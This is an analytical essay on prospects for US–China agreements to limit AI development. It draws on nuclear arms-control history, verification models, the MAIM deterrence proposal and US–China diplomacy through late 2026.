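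Soviet leaders objected to this order. Their country would have to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States kept its bombs for an unstated period and its expertise permanently. The Soviet Union would also have no veto over punishment by a UN in which most members sided with Washington. Five days after the Americans presented their plan, Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse. States would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out controls separately. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

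*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers the years from 1944 to 1951 and describes a rare opportunity, when influential Americans seriously considered giving up a nuclear monopoly. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the loss of that opportunity on growing hostility, fears for sovereignty, political manoeuvring in Washington and excessive secrecy, which damaged both trust and the quality of debate. Hatz also reviews a 2025 RAND study, in which Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on the terms offered. They argue that a plan that preserves one country's lead will not look fair to its rival, however well diplomats present it.

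If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, better diplomacy might have saved the Baruch Plan, whereas Boudreaux and colleagues imply that it had little chance while only one side had the bomb. The second view seems more likely, because Stalin had little reason to stop. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained details of an American design.

The Americans also overestimated their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to catch up, but it took four. A government that expects to stay ahead for that long will not give up much to avoid a race.

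Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of an international monopoly in 2024, this time for AI. It has the same attraction as in 1946, because if only one international laboratory could lawfully train frontier models, any other very large training run would be a breach. It also has the same difficulty, since the country with the most computing power would have to hand it over.

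### What the superpowers later agreed

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the first limit in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were easier to confuse with earthquakes. Washington wanted seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, and Moscow would accept no more than three.

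The NPT followed in 1968. The main obstacle had been an American plan for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed partly by West German sailors. After the United States dropped the plan, the two superpowers presented identical drafts in August 1967. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that arms control helped both of them contain challenges to their joint dominance that they feared could lead to war. This made it easier for them to restrain other countries than to restrain themselves.

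| Agreement | What it limited | How the two sides checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other intelligence | Ran out in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against missiles | Satellites and other intelligence | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, and inspectors for 13 years | The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
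| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Satellites, data exchanges, up to 18 inspections a year | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in February 2026 |

By the time of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the Soviet Union had caught up in land-based missiles, and neither side could attack without being devastated in return. Satellites could count missile silos, which took a long time to build and were hard to conceal. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide missiles from them.

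SALT I capped launchers because satellites could count them. Satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried, and the United States was already replacing single warheads with three, so the number of warheads kept rising. A limit on AI training could have a similar effect. If two states capped the number of chips in a training run, their developers would work harder to get more from each chip, and outsiders could not measure those gains.

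The United States and the Soviet Union did not need the same motives to sign the ABM Treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as reasons to negotiate, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the treaty. An AI agreement could likewise attract both officials who fear the technology and officials who only want to slow the rival down.

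The INF Treaty went much further than SALT. The Soviet Union had deployed new medium-range missiles against Europe, and from 1983 NATO deployed its own, so both sides had something to give up. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. A complete ban was easier to check than a ceiling because a single missile would prove a violation.

The arrangement at Votkinsk, a Soviet missile factory, is worth copying. The factory still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. American inspectors lived nearby and worked at the gate. They measured vehicles and containers large enough to hold the banned missile and could image the contents of some, but they did not go onto the production line. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. American officials had first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, but they backed away from this in 1987, when Moscow looked ready to agree,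 because their own agencies and contractors did not want Soviet visitors.

Boudreaux and colleagues conclude, in Hatz's summary, that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. Mutual vulnerability clearly helped, but the 1963 test ban shows that equal arsenals were not essential, since the United States then had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The two sides had recently frightened each other badly, and they chose a limit that each could verify from its own territory.

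Most of this structure is now gone. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that the Biden administration extended New START for five years in 2021 without conditions, although some experts wanted a shorter extension tied to new talks. The treaty allowed no further extension, and when the NPT's parties began their five-yearly review in New York in April 2026, no binding limit on the two largest arsenals remained. Their two previous reviews, in 2015 and 2022, had ended without an agreed text. The lack of limits gives countries without nuclear weapons another reason to say the five nuclear powers have neglected their promise to negotiate disarmament.

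Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contains no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin himself described its aims as modest and said that no country would be compelled to follow it. An AI agreement would therefore have to start while arms control between the major powers is at its weakest in decades.

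### Why such agreements are rare

Two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing not to build weapons, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the inspections that could remove this fear are the obstacle, because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a base has no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement has to allow enough inspection to reassure one side without endangering the other, and sometimes no level of inspection can do both.

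A simplified version of their model shows how this happens. Suppose a state that arms in secret has a 20% chance of success in the coming period. Success would leave it 40 units better off than it would be with no agreement, and the attempt reduces its payoff by 1 unit. The temptation to cheat is then 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7 units.

An agreement saves both sides the cost of a race, and the other side can offer up to 12 units of that saving as a reward for compliance. A cheater loses the reward if it succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the other side detects the attempt. If the chance of detection is *t*, the state complies when:

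(0.2 + 0.8t) × reward ≥ 7

Spying alone might give a *t* of 10%. The expected loss is then 0.28 × 12, or about 3.4, so the state cheats. Inspectors raise *t*, but what they learn also increases what the inspecting side could gain by breaking the agreement. That side will stay only if the agreement gives it at least as much, which leaves less for the reward.

| Chance of detection | Expected loss from cheating if inspections reveal little else | Expected loss if inspections reveal a lot |
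|---|---|---|
| 10% (spying only) | 3.4 (reward 12) | 3.4 (reward 12) |
| 60% | 7.5 (reward 11) | 6.1 (reward 9) |
| 90% | 9.2 (reward 10) | 5.5 (reward 6) |

Detection of 60% is enough when inspections reveal little else. If they reveal a lot else, the loss never reaches 7, and stricter inspection eventually makes matters worse.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods, which together cover almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to keep Germany weak, but Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how weak British forces were. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that they could monitor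 without entering each other's territory.

Coe and Vaynman's theory fits the test ban and the gate at Votkinsk well. It is less convincing on the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. They consider those treaties reliably verifiable through espionage, but Downs and colleagues found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. States may sometimes sign because they overestimate what their own spies can detect.

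### What an inspector would learn about AI

Missile inspectors who measured containers at factory gates learned almost nothing about how to build a missile. Inspections would be riskier for AI developers, because some of their most valuable secrets are ideas about training methods. An inspector skilled enough to recognise a forbidden experiment could remember its main idea and share it back home. How much a rival could learn from inspections depends on what the agreement limits.

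| What the agreement limits | What inspectors have to see | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Buildings, racks, suppliers' records | Total capacity, and the layout of power and cooling |
| Size of training runs | Records of what the chips did, and samples of the work | Schedules, and some training methods |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests of unreleased models | What the best models can do, including in cyberattacks |
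| Certain kinds of research | Code, experiments, staff | Nearly everything |

Of these limits, a cap on chips is the most like SALT, while a ban on certain research least resembles anything rivals have managed to verify. Checks that reveal only whether a declared job matches the record could make a limit on training runs more acceptable, if engineers can make them work between governments that distrust each other.

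The United States would worry about revealing its laboratories' methods, which others want to copy, while China might not want Washington to know exactly how short of chips it is, much as Britain hid its weakness from France. After the bombing of Iran's declared nuclear sites, both countries would also worry that an attacker could use a list of their data centres to choose targets.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the same reasoning to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a system that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian systems are often identical and inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading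 states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from large markets.

The cartel would make later limits on military AI easier to check. It would do less about a commercial model that escapes its developer's control or helps someone make a pathogen, since a model can be dangerous without being labelled military.

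### What the United States and China want

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would not accept attempts by international bodies to impose central control of AI. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent said on his return that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers were already using.

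A serious argument for this policy is that a global body would bind governments that obey rules and shield those that break them. A country that is well ahead can also pause for safety work without losing its lead, whereas one that is level with its rival can't. Bessent adds that China talks about guardrails because the United States is ahead. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it, and American officials tend to treat any slowdown as a loss. The Baruch Plan also suggests that a large lead can make the other side less willing to sign an agreement.

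China has argued for a global body since at least July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed what became WAICO and warned against AI becoming exclusive to a few countries and companies. The case for universal rules is that frontier AI will affect everyone, and that terms set by two governments will have little legitimacy elsewhere.

China has offered much less on its own restraint. It has not proposed that foreign inspectors visit its laboratories, and WAICO's published aims do not limit anyone's models. Lizzi Lee, a contributor to DigiChina's forum on the Beijing summit, expects China to seek guardrails while speeding up its work on AI agents, which it sees as a chance to leap ahead. Global rules that ended American chip controls but left Chinese laboratories alone would suit China very well. American officials are right to notice this, though China could make a similar complaint about Bessent's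 wish to write American values into AI rules and "roll those out to the world", quoted in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

### Halting superintelligence by treaty

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop the race before anyone builds superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public supports it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, both signed. The 2025 draft treaty that proposes inspecting data centres would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps training and restricts some research.

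Their best argument is that if nobody can control a superintelligent system, the country that builds one first loses along with everybody else. A government that believed this would want to stop as long as its rival did too, so diplomats would face a coordination problem instead of a free-riding problem. In the example above, neither side would be tempted to cheat if the prize were worthless.

Neither government appears to believe it, and some experts doubt it. Uncertainty about where the danger begins would also bring back free-riding, as Barrett found. A ban on research would reveal more to inspectors than other kinds of limit. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, identifies another obstacle. It cites the 1946 Baruch Plan as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so is in everyone's interest, and recommends making the concession politically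 easier for them. That may help with public opinion, but the Soviet objection was about security as well as pride.

Advocates can reply that governments' beliefs change quickly after a shock, and that a finished draft would then be useful. This seems right, since the Acheson–Lilienthal panel had only a few months to invent its scheme and no tested way of checking it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

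In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a different kind of restraint, adapted from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could attack and survive. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, each power knows that if it races to build superintelligence, its rivals will try to disable the project. The rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to cyberattacks on data centres, and bomb them as a last resort. The proposal also includes measures to strengthen the American AI industry and to keep dangerous systems from terrorists.

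MAIM has the advantage of needing no treaty, trust or inspectors. Data centres are large and vulnerable, and the major powers already spy on one another. MAIM could also create some of the mutual vulnerability that Boudreaux and colleagues consider a condition for formal agreements. Two governments that can each ruin the other's project may prefer to negotiate.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND disputed the nuclear parallel soon after the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) appeared. The main difference is that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, which everyone can see, while a state relying on MAIM would have to attack first, in response to research progress it can only estimate. If it acts too early, it starts a conflict over an ordinary model, and if it waits too long, the other side has already succeeded. Sabotage may also delay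 a rival by only a few months, and the threat of it encourages developers to hide and harden their data centres, which makes later estimates less accurate.

Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues sets out three ways to avoid such attacks: protect AI facilities so that attacks look futile, threaten retaliation, or reassure the rival through openness and shared technology. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so even an imaginary breakthrough could provoke a strike.

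James Fearon argues in his chapter that AGI will not let one nuclear power disarm another or block its missiles reliably, since nobody can rehearse such an operation and the defender has many ways to adapt. If he is right, even a large AI lead would not make it safe to attack China or the United States, and winning the race is worth less than both governments assume. In the example above, halving the prize from 40 to 20 lowers the temptation to cheat from 7 to 3, and spying alone would then be enough to sustain the agreement. Persuading leaders that the prize is smaller could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspection would.

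### Narrow agreements

Officials on both sides have shown most interest in a smaller deal. In Beijing in May 2026, Bessent described a protocol to ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University interprets this as shifting the conversation from military competition to a threat both countries share, such as criminals using AI to attack banks. The NPT is an encouraging precedent, since the superpowers restrained third parties before they restrained themselves. Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, likewise prefer practical rules for particular sectors to a grand nuclear-style framework.

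Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, which criminals can download like anyone else. A serious protocol on non-state actors would therefore have to cover the release of powerful weights, making it broader than it first appears. It would restrain China's own industry and one of its main sources of influence abroad, and American open-weight developers would have to accept the same rule.

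Agreements about the use of AI are easier to reach. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, which is probably why it was possible. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI only in general terms. Neither government could verify such a promise, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. The promise still requires little sacrifice and may influence how armed forces write their procedures.

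### The conditions in late 2026

The best American and Chinese models perform almost equally well, but the United States has more capacity to build the next ones. In March, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited by Fudan University. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30. But private investment in AI is about 23 times larger in the United States, which also has five times China's share of the computing power in the largest known clusters. The United States can therefore expect its lead to grow, and China would probably regard a freeze on computing power as another Baruch Plan, meant to preserve an American advantage.

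China's nuclear policy shows how it responds to proposed limits when it is the weaker power. It has about 600 warheads, compared with some 3,700 in the American military stockpile, and has long refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Trump told Fox News in November that Chinese leaders answer requests to stop building by asking whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi's statement in Shenzhen did not repeat the usual demand for cuts first, which may mean China is slightly more willing to negotiate.

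Parity between rivals can make negotiation easier, but it can also make the race worse if negotiation fails. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous because each has a real chance of winning and so a stronger reason to neglect safety.

Shared fear has grown during 2026, mainly over cyberattacks. Anthropic's limited release of its model Mythos in the spring alarmed officials in both Washington and Beijing. Lee reports that Chinese officials first dismissed it as hype or an excuse to deny China access, then began to worry that American companies could keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems remained exposed. This fear of American capability can lead to an agreement, but it can just as easily lead China to speed up its own programme. There is much less sign that either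 leadership fears losing control of its own systems enough to slow their development.

Experts disagree about whether speed itself is dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but competition gives both sides a reason to conceal what they have. As long as it does, Brundage's concern looks better founded.

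Satellites can find very large new data centres, so monitoring is good enough for a SALT-style limit on them, but not for a limit on what happens inside them. Counting the chips in each country would also miss the computing power it rents abroad. AsiaOne reports that the American restrictions of November 2026 cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent time. A limit on either rival would therefore have to include the third countries that host its computing. This problem did not arise under SALT, because neither superpower could rent missile silos.

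Politics in Washington is unfavourable to a deal with China. In the spring of 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell China technology it could use to overtake the United States. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip restrictions and the changing balance in Washington as threats to the détente. Trump has more freedom than most presidents to make a deal because the politicians most likely to call it weak belong to his own party, though he has so far used that freedom on trade.

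Neither the Chinese officials who distrust American technology nor those who want faster development have an obvious reason to welcome foreign inspectors. In practice, China's leaders don't need a legislature's approval, so they could sign an agreement more quickly. But China lacks the independent press and opposition parties that might expose a violation, which makes outside checks more important to Washington.

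Disputes over other subjects have repeatedly stalled arms control. President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and China dropped nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan after a single meeting in November 2023. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the U.S. administration changed and the second round never took place.
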